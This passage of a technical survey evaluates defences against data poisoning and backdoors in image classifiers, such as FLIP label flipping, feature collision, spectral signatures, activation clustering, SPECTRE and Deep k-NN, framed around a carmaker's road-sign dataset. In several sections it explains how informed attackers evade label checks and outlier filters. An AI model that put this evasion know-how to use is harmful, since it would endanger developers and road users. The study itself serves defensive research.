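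Dey and Islam used FLIP to change 1,500 labels in CIFAR-10 so that a model would classify dogs carrying the trigger as cats. Of the changed labels, 1,416 were on dog photographs, and 1,499 of the new labels were "cat". About 28% of the 5,000 dog photographs therefore had a wrong label. Dogs were still far less likely than cats to have the label "cat", so that condition of the proof holds. But confident learning assumes that the chance of an error doesn't depend on the image, and the attack violates this assumption by selecting particular dogs.

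Each of the four models still trains on about three quarters of the changed labels, so splitting the data doesn't restore the assumption. The estimated joint distribution might show an unusual number of dogs labelled "cat", but a high count doesn't show its cause. In ImageNet, for example, the largest entry was 645 missiles labelled "projectile", two classes that overlap.

Concentration also weakens the neighbour check. If the attacker changes the labels of many similar dogs, each has neighbours with the same false label, so the check finds less disagreement.

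### The same check on different features

Dey and Islam wanted to know whether checks miss these labels because of the calculation or because of the features they use. They kept the attack and the checks the same and changed only the source of the features. One source was the network trained on the poisoned labels, whose features many backdoor defences examine. Another was DINOv2, a public image model that had never seen the CIFAR-10 labels. As a control, they used a network of the first type trained on clean labels, which a developer who needs the check would not have.

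For the dog-to-cat attack, the neighbour check had an AUROC of 0.546 on the poisoned network's features, close to guessing. It reached 0.967 on DINOv2 features and 0.995 on the clean network's features. The clean network's result shows that ordinary supervised features are good enough for finding wrong labels. The poisoned network's features fail because that network had also learned the false labels. Jha and colleagues had already observed that the representations of the relabelled images merge with those of the target class during training.

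The same pattern appears in AUPRC, where random guessing would give 0.03. For each class, the prototype audit in this table calculates a provisional average, drops the 20% of examples farthest from it, and calculates the final average from the rest.

| Source of the features | Neighbours, truck to deer | Neighbours, dog to cat | Prototypes, truck to deer | Prototypes, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
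| Network trained on poisoned labels | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, small version | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2, larger version | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Network trained on clean labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The poisoned network's loss was better than its features at identifying the falsely labeled images. Ranking the images from high to low loss gave an AUROC of 0.893 for truck to deer and 0.757 for dog to cat, although AUPRC was only 0.355 and 0.102. The network had fitted many of the false labels, but its loss was still somewhat higher on them than on the correct ones.

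### How many good images a check deletes

SPECTRE, a defence that applies robust statistics to the trained network's features, stops FLIP in some cases. Jha and colleagues found that, for a truck-to-deer attack with 1,500 changes, SPECTRE reduced attack success to 1.7%, while two older defences left it at 86.3% and 79.4%. Dey and Islam reproduced this result, getting 1.0%, and then measured how much data SPECTRE needs to delete.

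The table shows how many correctly labelled images each method must delete to catch 90% of the changed labels. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all look for an unusual subgroup or direction in the poisoned network's features for each class. The prototype audit uses DINOv2.

| Method | Good images deleted, truck to deer | Good images deleted, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype audit | 69 | 2,082 |
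| SPECTRE | 8,555 | Did not reach 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | Did not reach 90% |
| High loss | 14,382 | 29,393 |

SPECTRE and spectral signatures failed to catch 90% of the changed dog-to-cat labels even when they deleted half of every class. Part of this inefficiency comes from not knowing which class the attacker targeted. When the experimenters gave SPECTRE the target class, it caught 82.8% of the changed labels and deleted 1,739 good images, which made it roughly as efficient as the prototype audit.

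Label-independent features, such as DINOv2's, help only checks that compare an image with its label. Activation clustering ignores labels, and its AUROC within the cat class fell from 0.903 to 0.122 on the DINOv2 features. The method looks for a cluster that the attack created in the poisoned network, and DINOv2 has no such cluster because it never learned the backdoor.

The full prototype procedure took about 8% longer than training the network once, because of the added DINOv2 calculation. SPECTRE took twice as long as one training run, because the developer must train on the poisoned data and then train again after the deletions.

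### When the better ranking gives the worse model

For each check, Dey and Islam deleted the same number of highest-scoring images (2,728 for dog to cat) and trained a new network on the rest. Every check in this table uses DINOv2 features.

| Check, dog to cat | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success after retraining | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of disagreeing neighbours | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% | 90.5% |
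| Similarity to neighbours | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% | 90.7% |
| Prototype audit | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% | 91.7% |
| Prototype audit, trimmed averages | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% | 92.0% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% | 90.6% |

Confident learning had a higher AUROC than either prototype audit but left an attack success rate of 67.3%, compared with 25.7% for the trimmed audit. It also had the higher AUROC for car to truck. For truck to deer, the trimmed audit had the higher AUROC and left an attack success rate of 0.2%, compared with 51.3% for confident learning.

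Each check deletes only about the top 5% of its ranking, so AUPRC is a better guide here than AUROC, but the check with the higher AUPRC isn't always the best one. The similarity check beat the neighbour count on both measures but still produced a slightly worse model for truck to deer and dog to cat. A developer therefore has to compare label checks by the attack success rate after retraining, and can measure that only in a rehearsal with planted poison.

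### Similar classes and an attacker who knows the check

Averaged over three training runs, the trimmed prototype audit reduced attack success from 99.7% to 0.2% for truck to deer, but only from 94.7% to 24.3% for dog to cat. To find out why, the experimenters counted how many images in the source class someone could relabel without the new label differing from those of most of their neighbours. The count was 0 for truck to deer and 265 for dog to cat. It was 82 for cat to dog and 72 for car to truck, and about 24% of the attack survived in both of these cases.

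The count distinguished the truck-to-deer attack from the other three but did not predict how much of an attack would survive, since counts of 72 and 265 gave the same result. Of the 90 possible pairs of classes, 29 have a count of zero, and the experiment covered only one of those. In the carmaker's data, the pair of 60 and 80 km/h signs is probably more like the pair of dogs and cats than the pair of trucks and deer.

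An attacker who knows the check can make only label changes that the check scores as normal. The prototype audit was the best check against an unaware attacker, but against this one it caught only 1.4% of the labels changed from dog to cat. The cruder neighbour count caught 58.5% of the same changes and was harder to evade. At one level of caution, only five changes could stay below its limit, compared with 579 for the prototype audit.

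Hiding the changes also weakened the attack. In another test, the developer deleted 5% of the data, and the informed attacker's success rate was between 14% and 24%. Without any deletion, the success rate was only four or five percentage points higher, far below the unrestricted attack's 94.7%. Catching 45% of the changes instead of 28% lowered the success rate by about two points, which was within chance variation. Dey and Islam warn that a more capable attacker might do better, because theirs could choose which labels to change but not what the new labels would be.

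They also list several limits on the main results. The experiments cover one dataset, one network design, one trigger that worked and one poison rate, 3%. DINOv2 was already well suited to images like those in CIFAR-10. Without training on the dataset's labels, it can classify 96.3% of the dataset's images correctly by comparing them with their neighbours. Nobody has shown that the neighbour check works on medical scans or industrial images, which may differ more from DINOv2's training data. The 90% comparison needs a cut-off that only someone who knows which samples are poisoned can set. At a cut-off a developer could use, the check caught 91.3% of the truck-to-deer changes but 67.7% of the dog-to-cat changes. The experiments also tested only deleting suspicious samples, not relabelling them or giving them less weight.

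### Poison with correct labels

Even a perfect label-error detector would miss clean-label poison, because the labels are correct. Confident learning estimates how often the given label differs from the true one, but a photograph of a 50 km/h sign with a faint wave pattern added is still correctly labelled "50 km/h". Its nearest neighbours are likely to be other 50 km/h signs, and any competent model gives the label a high probability.

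A label-error tool may still flag some clean-label poison, even though its labels are correct. Turner, Tsipras and Madry altered their images to make them harder to learn from, which could lower a model's confidence in the correct label. Feature-collision poison moves an image close to another class in the feature space, so its neighbours may have a different label. But a person normally checks the labels that the tool flags, and would confirm that the label is correct and return the poisoned image to the dataset.

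### Poison that a model learns quickly

When the training images contain the trigger, loss may also be misleading, because it can be lower on poisoned samples than on clean ones. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, including clean-label ones. In all nine, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones during the first few passes through the data. For six of the attacks, the average loss on poisoned samples was almost zero after two passes. A trigger that always appears with the same label is easier to learn than the varied patterns in clean images.

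Co-Teaching and similar methods keep low-loss samples because they expect mislabelled samples to have a high loss. On data with these triggers, they would tend to keep the poison and discard difficult clean images, such as a sign half covered by snow. *BackdoorBench* (2024) also found that the loss usually fell faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones, especially at higher poison rates. There were exceptions with the BadNets attack, where the loss was no lower on poisoned samples.

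In the FLIP results, by contrast, the changed labels had a higher loss than the others. No training image in a FLIP attack contains the trigger, so the network probably has to learn many of these labels against the visible evidence. For example, an ordinary dog is labeled "cat", with no sticker in the image to explain the label. The timing also differs, since Li and colleagues looked at the first passes through the data and Dey and Islam used a fully trained network.

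The loss also depends on what the scoring model has already learned. A stickered stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign should have a high loss under a model that wasn't trained on stickered signs, but a low loss under one that has learned the backdoor. Confident learning has the same weakness. If the carmaker's data contain 50 such photographs, each of the four models trains on about 37 of them. If those are enough for a model to learn the backdoor, it will give the false label a high probability on the photographs it wasn't trained on, and confident learning won't flag them.

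One remedy is to find a clean subset and train the scoring model on that. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) relies on the observation that a model trained only on clean data has a high loss on poisoned samples. The method can confidently identify about 5% of a dataset as clean, or 2,500 of the carmaker's photographs, which is enough to start most defences that need trusted data. The observation is easiest to explain when the poisoned samples have wrong labels. If a sign is correctly labelled but has a faint wave pattern, a model trained on clean signs would probably still recognise it, so the loss would be low.

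Deleting the samples with the lowest loss is not a reliable alternative. Li and colleagues point out that some poisoned samples keep a high loss, and that 50 or 100 of them are enough for several strong attacks. Later in training, many clean samples have a low loss as well. Their own method therefore widens the difference in three steps:

1. During the first 20 of 100 passes, whenever the loss on a sample falls below 0.5, training pushes it back up. Clean samples stay near that value, while the loss on many poisoned ones falls so quickly that it ends up lower.
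2. The method then sets aside the 1% of samples with the lowest loss as suspects.
3. For the rest of training, it lowers the loss on the other samples and raises it on the suspects, so that the network unlearns the link between trigger and label.

On German traffic signs, this reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 99.4% to 7.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 96.8% to 95.3%. One attack, which blends another picture faintly into each image, still succeeded 24.6% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that this kind of trigger resembles natural features of the background.

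The method works better against heavy poisoning than light poisoning. It assumes many more poisoned samples than suspects, and the difference in loss shrinks as the poison rate falls. If 50 of the carmaker's 50,000 photographs are poisoned, the 500 suspects include at least 450 clean ones, and the method trains the network to get those wrong.

### Measuring what each sample contributes

Data valuation measures how much a sample helps the model rather than whether its label is wrong. In *A Unified Framework for Task-Driven Data Quality Management*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2021) ran the same valuation tools on accidental noise and on deliberate poison. A developer needs this comparison before relying on a data-quality tool for security.

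The simplest tool, leave-one-out, trains the model with and without a sample and compares the accuracy. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages the gain over all subsets S of the other samples:

v(i) = (1/n) Σ [U(S with i) − U(S)] / (number of subsets the size of S).

U(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on S, measured on trusted validation data. Nobody can train a model on every subset of a large dataset, so practical versions use random subsets or replace the model with a nearest-neighbour classifier. Influence functions and TracIn instead estimate from the training process how much each sample changed the loss on the validation data.

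Wang and colleagues compared these tools with their own, DataSifter. It trains a small model on each of 4,000 random subsets, learns to predict the accuracy a subset will give, and selects the set of samples with the highest predicted accuracy.

| Defect | Dataset | Share of samples affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor trigger | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | 20% | DataSifter found 90% after checking 51% fewer images than the other tools |
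| Clean-label poison (feature collision) | 500 CIFAR-10 images | 10% | DataSifter found 90% after checking 75% fewer images |
| Random noise in the image | CIFAR-10 images | 25% | DataSifter found 90% after checking 67% fewer images |
| Wrong labels | Spam emails | 15% | Other tools found more of the errors than DataSifter |
| Wrong labels | 500 CIFAR-10 images | 25% | No tool was particularly effective |

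The tool that was best at finding poison was thus not the best at finding wrong labels. The nearest-neighbour version of the Shapley value did slightly better than the others on the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. With random noise, however, it flagged a number of clean images before it found the bad ones, because it gives a value of zero to images unlike any others and a negative value to some clean images near a different class. A tool's ability to find wrong labels is therefore a poor guide to its ability to find other defects, whether accidental or deliberate.

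These datasets were small and heavily poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 20%, a fifth of the training set contributes little to accuracy on clean images, so a subset without the poisoned images scores noticeably better. In the carmaker's data, removing 50 poisoned photographs out of 50,000 would hardly change clean accuracy, which is all the tools measure. The 300 validation images were clean, so they contained no trigger that could reveal the backdoor.

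Computing time is another obstacle. Training the small models for DataSifter took up to five hours with subsets drawn from only 1,000 images. When Wang and colleagues moved to 10,000 images, leave-one-out and all but one version of the Shapley value did not finish within 24 hours.

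## Experiments with outlier removal

Outlier removal usually takes far less computation than data valuation. The developer scores each sample by how unusual it is and deletes the highest-scoring ones before training. EASA's objective DM-04 permits this step but doesn't require it. As a defence, it relies on the assumption that a poisoned sample closely resembling clean ones should have little effect on the model, so the attacker has to make it different in some way.

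### Five ways to score a sample

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five such scores. To see how they work, suppose the carmaker describes each photograph by two numbers. Speed-limit signs average (2, 0) and stop signs average (−2, 0), and most of the variation is in the first number. One photograph labelled "speed limit" is at (−1, 3), and a more typical one is at (2.5, 0.5).

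| Score | Formula | Photograph at (−1, 3) | Photograph at (2.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the class centre | ‖x − μ(y)‖ | 4.24 | 0.71 |
| Distance along the line between the centres | absolute value of (μ₁ − μ₂) · (x − μ(y)) | 12 | 2 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | distance from x to its fifth-nearest sample | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Training loss | max(0, 1 − y θ · x) | 2 | 0 |
| Distance from the principal components | ‖x − VVᵀx‖ | 3 | 0.5 |

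μ(y) is the average of all samples with the same label as x, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of the two classes. In the training loss, y is 1 for speed-limit signs and −1 for stop signs, and θ = (1, 0) holds the weights of a linear model trained on all the data. V contains the directions in which the data vary most, here only the horizontal axis, so the last score measures what is left of the sample after subtracting its projection onto that axis. The neighbour distances are invented because they depend on the other photographs.

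Developers often set the threshold so that the filter deletes a fixed share of the data. Deleting 5% of each class removes about 2,500 of the carmaker's 50,000 photographs.

The scores are also calculated from data that may include the poison. If an attacker adds five near-copies within 0.1 of the photograph at (−1, 3), that photograph's nearest-neighbour distance falls from 2.4 to 0.1 or less. The class centre is much harder to move. With 4,000 clean speed-limit photographs, the six poisoned photographs shift the centre by less than 0.01.

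### A limit on the damage

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calculated a limit on the damage that any attacker could do against a filter that combines the first two scores in the table. Such a limit is useful because an experiment with known attacks cannot show that a filter will stop a new one.

Suppose the attacker adds εn samples to n clean ones, and let F be the set of all samples that the filter permits. For any model θ, define

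U(θ) = average loss of θ on the clean data + ε × largest loss of θ on any sample in F.

The smallest value of U over all models is approximately an upper limit on the average test loss of the defender's trained model. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together. Since losses are never negative, this model's loss on the clean data alone is no higher than its total loss. Its total loss is no higher than that of any other model θ, and the poison adds at most ε times the largest permitted loss to the total for θ.

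For example, if a model has an average clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 2 on any permitted sample, then 3% poison gives a limit of 0.03 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.09. The loss function used here is at least 1 for every misclassified sample, so the error rate cannot exceed 9%. If the filter permits samples with a loss of 20, the limit rises to 0.63, which is too high to be useful.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

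- The average loss on clean training data must be close to the average loss on test data.
- Deleting outliers from the clean data must not change the model much.
- The loss must be convex in the model's weights, so that training cannot get stuck in a poor solution. This excludes neural networks trained in the usual way.

The developer also needs the clean data to calculate the limit. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using the limit to compare defences on known datasets at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

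The filter had the advantage of being given the true class centres, but the results still varied greatly between datasets. With 30% poison added, the certified limit on the error rate was 7% for images of the digits 1 and 7, and 10% for photographs of dogs and fish. No attack the team tried raised the error above 4% on either dataset. But on IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews labelled as positive or negative, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%.

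The two digits are far apart in the data, so hardly any sample can pass the filter and still do harm. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, and the centres of the two classes are close together. An attacker therefore has many more ways to build a harmful review within the permitted distance.

A real developer has to estimate the centres from data that may be poisoned. With up to 5% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify the two image datasets. With 30%, the attacker could shift the centres enough to change what the filter permitted, and the error on the digits rose to 40%.

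The carmaker would learn little about backdoors from even a good certificate, because it limits only the average loss on ordinary inputs. The condition about deleting clean outliers is also a problem, because the thresholds in the paper's illustrations exclude at least 30% of the clean data, and the calculation treats those samples as if they had stayed in the training set.

### Many points that each pass the filter

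Koh and colleagues then looked for attacks that would get past all five scores. The attacker could add up to 3% poisoned data and knew the clean training data, the test set and the training method. The defender used one of the scores to delete 5% of each class, then trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. The team rated each attack by its result against the score that limited it most.

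| Dataset | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, spam or not | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB reviews | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1.3% | about 8% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.7% | little change |

For Enron, 3% poison is about 124 messages added to 4,137. A different attack on the same data raised the error to 13% with 1% poison.

The attacks place poisoned samples close together and keep each one within the permitted distance of its class centre. The grouping defeats the nearest-neighbour distance and often the training loss and principal components as well, because the model and the components adapt to a group more than to a single point. Staying within the permitted distance defeats the other two scores. Koh and colleagues prove that grouping does not weaken the attack for this type of model, because any result the attacker can achieve with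 many different permitted samples is also achievable with copies of just two, one in each class. Deleting exact duplicates would not help much, since the attacker can make the copies differ with small random changes.

Samples that each look acceptable can do so much damage together because an attacker can coordinate them. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 clean values that average 0, and a filter accepts anything from −3 to 3. Adding thirty accidental errors of size 2.9, each equally likely to be positive or negative, would typically move the average by about 0.015. If an attacker makes all thirty positive, the average moves by 0.084, more than five times as far. The filter accepts all thirty in both cases because it checks each value separately.

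Some scores were more useful than others. Without a limit on the distance to the class centre, an attacker can change the model almost arbitrarily. Adding the distance along the line between the centres lowered the error by a few percentage points, but the nearest-neighbour and principal-component scores made no difference. The training loss was much more effective when the defender used a training algorithm or loss function that the attacker had not planned for.

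These attacks differ from the ones a carmaker should worry about most. A rise in error from 3% to 24% would be obvious on a clean test set, and a person reading the poisoned emails might notice that they made no sense. The models were also much simpler than a road-sign network. The experiment is still good evidence that a sample can pass an outlier filter and do harm.

### Feature collision

Clean-label poison can also affect a single chosen input without lowering average accuracy. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, called their method feature collision. The attacker picks a target image t, which the model should later misclassify, and a base image b from another class. The poisoned image x is the one that minimises

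‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where f gives the network's features and β controls how closely x must resemble the base. If the base is a speed-limit sign and the target is a stop sign, a reviewer sees a speed-limit sign and accepts the label, but the network represents the image almost as it represents the stop sign. To fit the label, training moves the boundary between the classes, and the stop sign may end up on the wrong side. Nobody has to alter the target itself.

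In one test, the team retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. Adding one poisoned photograph made the network misclassify the chosen target in all 1,099 trials, while average accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points. This was an easy case for the attacker because the layer had 2,048 weights and could fit every training example exactly.

When Shafahi and colleagues retrained the whole network, a single poisoned image no longer worked, because the network changed its features and moved the image back to its own class. With 50 poisoned images, each containing a faint overlay of the target, the attack made the network misclassify a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. In another pair of classes, the attack succeeded for 53% of random targets and 70% of targets that the network had classified correctly but with low confidence. The researchers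 describe these low-confidence targets as outliers, far from the other training samples in their class.

### Deep k-NN

A colliding image has one class's label but lies among images of another class in feature space. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used this mismatch to detect such images in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. Their method finds each image's k nearest neighbours and deletes the image if its label isn't the most common one among them. This is similar to the neighbour check for wrong labels, except that no person reviews the image before it is deleted.

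They compared it on CIFAR-10 with deleting the images farthest from their class centre. They also tested the convex polytope attack, in which several poisoned images surround the target in feature space.

| Method | Feature-collision poison removed | Clean images removed | Convex-polytope poison removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
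| Distance to class centre | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| Random deletion | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 47 of 510 | 10.0% |

Deep k-NN stopped every attack tested, but it used features from networks that the team had trained on clean data. A developer whose only dataset is untrusted has no such network. Dey and Islam later found that the neighbour check for changed labels performed about as well as guessing when the features came from a network trained on the poisoned data.

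The choice of k also matters. If k is more than twice the number of poisoned images, they cannot form a majority in any neighbourhood. The developer doesn't know that number, so Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the size of the largest class. The carmaker's largest class has 8,000 photographs, so k would be at least 8,000. A genuine stop sign, from a class of 400, could then have at most 399 other stop signs among its neighbours, and images from a larger class could easily outnumber them. To avoid this, the method first duplicates the images in small classes until all classes are the same size.

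*Bullseye Polytope* (2020) shows how the defence can fail against a stronger attack. Poisoned images usually get past the defence when they outnumber the images in the target's true class. In one test, stopping the attack completely required discarding more than 70 samples, 45 of them clean.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Deep k-NN has done less well in recent tests. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) put 500 poisoned images into CIFAR-10, or 1% of the training set, and compared several defences. They report results for gradient matching, an attack that alters correctly labelled images so that training on them has the same effect as training the model to give the wrong answer for the target. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 19 of 20 trials.

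| Method | Poisoned images removed | All images removed | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 39 | 225 | 10% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 5% |
| Meta-Sift | 51 | 1,000 | 40% |
| SAGE | 480 | 897 | 5% |

EPIC is the closest of these to classical outlier removal. During training, it drops samples when few others would change the model in a similar direction. It deleted about 40% of the data and still missed 88% of the poisoned samples, but it did as well as SAGE when judged only by attack success.

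Across all the CIFAR-10 tests, Deep k-NN found between 19 and 219 of the 500 poisoned images, and 46% to 91% of the images it deleted were clean. Attack success still fell to between 0% and 20%. One explanation is that these attacks work only if most of the poisoned images stay in the training set. But in the gradient-matching test, accuracy also fell from 94.9% to 90.1%, and deleting 225 of 50,000 images can hardly explain that drop. Some other difference in the retraining may have lowered accuracy and also weakened the attack.

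SAGE compares each image with a small set that experts have verified, by default 20 clean images and two poisoned ones. This works better than looking for anything unusual, but anyone who has confirmed two poisoned images already knows about the attack. If the clean examples don't cover all classes evenly, the method deletes several times as many good images.

Outside image classification, *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes an attack on malware detectors that learn from labels supplied by antivirus programs. The attack succeeded 92% of the time on average without a defence, and the rate stayed close to that for most combinations of detector and defence. The paper's explanation is that most defences look for poison with unusual features, an abnormal loss or a consistent trigger, and this poison had none of these.

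### What the filters catch

Outlier removal does stop attackers who ignore it. None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past their filters. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that sanitization works against many dirty-label attacks and small visible patches, but struggles when the trigger differs from one image to the next. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) describes a favourable case in which poisoned samples lie much farther out than the clean samples in the target class, so a filter can remove them without a trusted reference set.

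How well outlier removal works depends largely on what the distance measures. Chen, Liu and colleagues measured distance from the average face image and removed no poison, while Deep k-NN used a network's features and the labels of nearby images. A filter for faulty camera readings might use only brightness or sharpness, and would then be unlikely to detect a feature collision.

### The cost in rare but valid samples

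A photograph of a sign half covered by snow may be as far from the class centre as a poisoned one. Suppose 500 of the carmaker's 50,000 photographs show such signs, and the filter deletes 2,500 photographs, including 400 of these. If the model's accuracy on snow-covered signs then falls from 90% to 50%, this lowers average accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, because these signs make up 1% of the test set. The carmaker could easily accept that loss in exchange for security without noticing that it came from snow-covered signs.

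Applying the 5% limit to each class separately protects the proportions between classes, but not the mix of conditions within a class. The filter could still remove most of the night-time stop signs while keeping 95% of all stop signs.

Studies of ordinary data cleaning have found this kind of selective loss. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) reports that a filter for pose annotations in construction robotics selectively rejected one group of body poses. A simple audit was misleading because the labels used to identify the poses were noisy, so the finding needed support from other measurements.

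*Beyond the Model* (2026) examines filters on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. Deleting a few heart-rate readings makes little difference to the record of a patient who has many, but a patient may have only one or two results for a blood test. Some filters remove whole patient records. The accompanying software shows which records each step deletes and how the deletions change the data.

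The carmaker could similarly count the photographs in each cell of its operational design domain before and after filtering. This would reveal the loss of snow scenes if weather was one of the listed parameters. The carmaker could also send outliers to a reviewer instead of deleting them. That would save the snow-covered signs, but the reviewer would probably let much of the clean-label poison back into the dataset. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images whose features had been altered but whose labels were correct.

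Deleting rare samples may help an attacker. Shafahi and colleagues had more success attacking targets far from the rest of their class. If the carmaker removes most images of snow-covered stop signs from its training data, the snowy signs its cars encounter on the road will lie farther from the remaining data and may be easier to target.

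## Experiments with detectors built for backdoors

Outlier filters can delete unusual but legitimate images, such as snow-covered signs, along with the poison. Detectors built for backdoors look for traces of the attack itself, usually inside a network that has already learned the backdoor. Such a network may classify both a stop sign with a sticker on it and a real speed-limit sign as "speed limit", but for different reasons, and its internal features may show the difference.

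### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, search each class for one direction in feature space along which poisoned samples stand out:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For every image xᵢ with a given label, record the features R(xᵢ) from one of the network's later layers and subtract the class average R̄.
3. Find the direction v in which these centred features vary most. With one image per row of a matrix, v is the matrix's top right singular vector.
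4. Give each image the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
5. Delete the highest-scoring images in every class, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the developer expects. Then train a new network on the rest.

The principal-component filter described earlier subtracts the main directions and scores what is left, but the spectral signatures method scores images along the main direction. It does this because a group of similar poisoned images can create that direction. If a share e of a class is poisoned and lies at distance d from the good images, it adds e(1 − e)d² to the variance in that direction.

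Suppose differences in lighting give a variance of 25 in one direction, the variance in every other direction is 1, and d, the distance between the clean and poisoned means, is 30. Poisoning 5% of the class adds about 43 to the variance in the direction of the poison, so v, the direction of greatest variance, points towards the poison. Poisoning 1% adds only about 9, so v points in the lighting direction and the method deletes unusually dark or bright photographs instead.

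Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups almost completely if d² ≥ 6σ²/e, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. This condition requires d to be at least about 11σ for 5% poison, and about 22σ for 50 poisoned photographs in a class of 4,000. The method may work at shorter distances, but the proof doesn't cover them.

In their main experiments on CIFAR-10, the team added 250 or 500 dirty-label images to a class of 5,000. With 250, or about 0.5% of the whole dataset, the method removed all the poison in half of the eight settings and left 57 poisoned images in the worst one. After retraining, the attack succeeded at most 0.8 percentage points more often than it did on a network trained on clean data. The method did not work when applied to raw pixels.

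The method also deletes images from clean classes. With a limit of 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean. Accuracy on clean images barely changed on CIFAR-10, but the carmaker has smaller classes. With 50 types of sign and a limit of 50 poisoned photographs, the method would delete 7.5% of the carmaker's dataset and 19% of its 400 stop signs.

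### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) also start by training a network on the suspect data. They take the outputs of its last hidden layer, group them by class and compress each sample's outputs to ten numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then splits every class into two clusters.

K-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the developer has to decide whether either one is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried several rules:

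- The size rule treats a cluster as poisoned if it is smaller than the largest share the developer thinks an attacker could have poisoned. Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, but some split 70/30.
- The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. For poisoned and clean speed-limit signs it was 0.13 and 0.11, too close for a reliable threshold.
- Exclusionary reclassification trains a new network without the cluster and uses it to classify the images left out. If more of them go to some other class than to their own label, the cluster is suspicious. This rule gave the best results.

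In a test on US road signs, the team added a Post-it-like mark to images of stop signs and labelled them as speed-limit signs. When 15% or 33% of a class was poisoned, activation clustering found every poisoned sign and flagged no good ones. The test gives little evidence about lighter poisoning, because the team could not plant a working backdoor by poisoning 10% or less of the class. On handwritten digits with 10% poison, activation clustering correctly classified 99.97% of samples as poisoned or good, compared with 58.6% when the team clustered the raw images.

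The method also lets reviewers check a suspicious cluster by looking at the average of its images, which is much faster than opening thousands of photographs. When Chen and colleagues averaged the images in their suspicious cluster, the result was visibly a stop sign with a note on it.

### SPECTRE

SPECTRE is designed to detect poison that ordinary variation would hide from spectral signatures. It estimates each class's average and covariance with methods that a minority of bad samples cannot distort much. It then whitens the features, rescaling them so that good samples vary equally in every direction.

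In the lighting example, whitening reduces the variance due to lighting from 25 to 1. With 1% poison, the variance in the poison's direction stays at about 10, which is now the largest. If the developer calculated the covariance from all the samples, as is usual, whitening would reduce the variance in that direction to 1 as well and hide the poison. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs cases in which filtering without whitening, or with this ordinary whitening, fails to reduce the share of poison.

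SPECTRE then ranks the samples by a score from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019):

τᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)ᵀ U (xᵢ − μ).

Here xᵢ is a sample's whitened features, μ is the average, and the matrix U gives more weight to directions with more variance than expected. Because U can cover several directions, the score can detect several groups of outliers, while the spectral signatures method uses only one direction.

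Like spectral signatures, SPECTRE needs a network trained on the suspect data and an upper limit on the amount of poison. Dey and Islam found that it reduced the damage from some label-only attacks but deleted thousands of good images. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on an attack against distillation, which condenses a training set into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE did not work reliably across the datasets, even though the experimenters searched only the class they had targeted.

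### STRIP

*STRIP* (2019), the detector that EASA gives as an example, checks inputs while a model is in use. It blends each incoming image with randomly chosen images from a held-out set and passes the blends through the model. If the incoming image has no trigger, the predictions should be uncertain or inconsistent, but a strong trigger survives the blending and keeps producing the attacker's label.

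The method measures this uncertainty as average entropy:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σⱼ pₙⱼ log₂ pₙⱼ,

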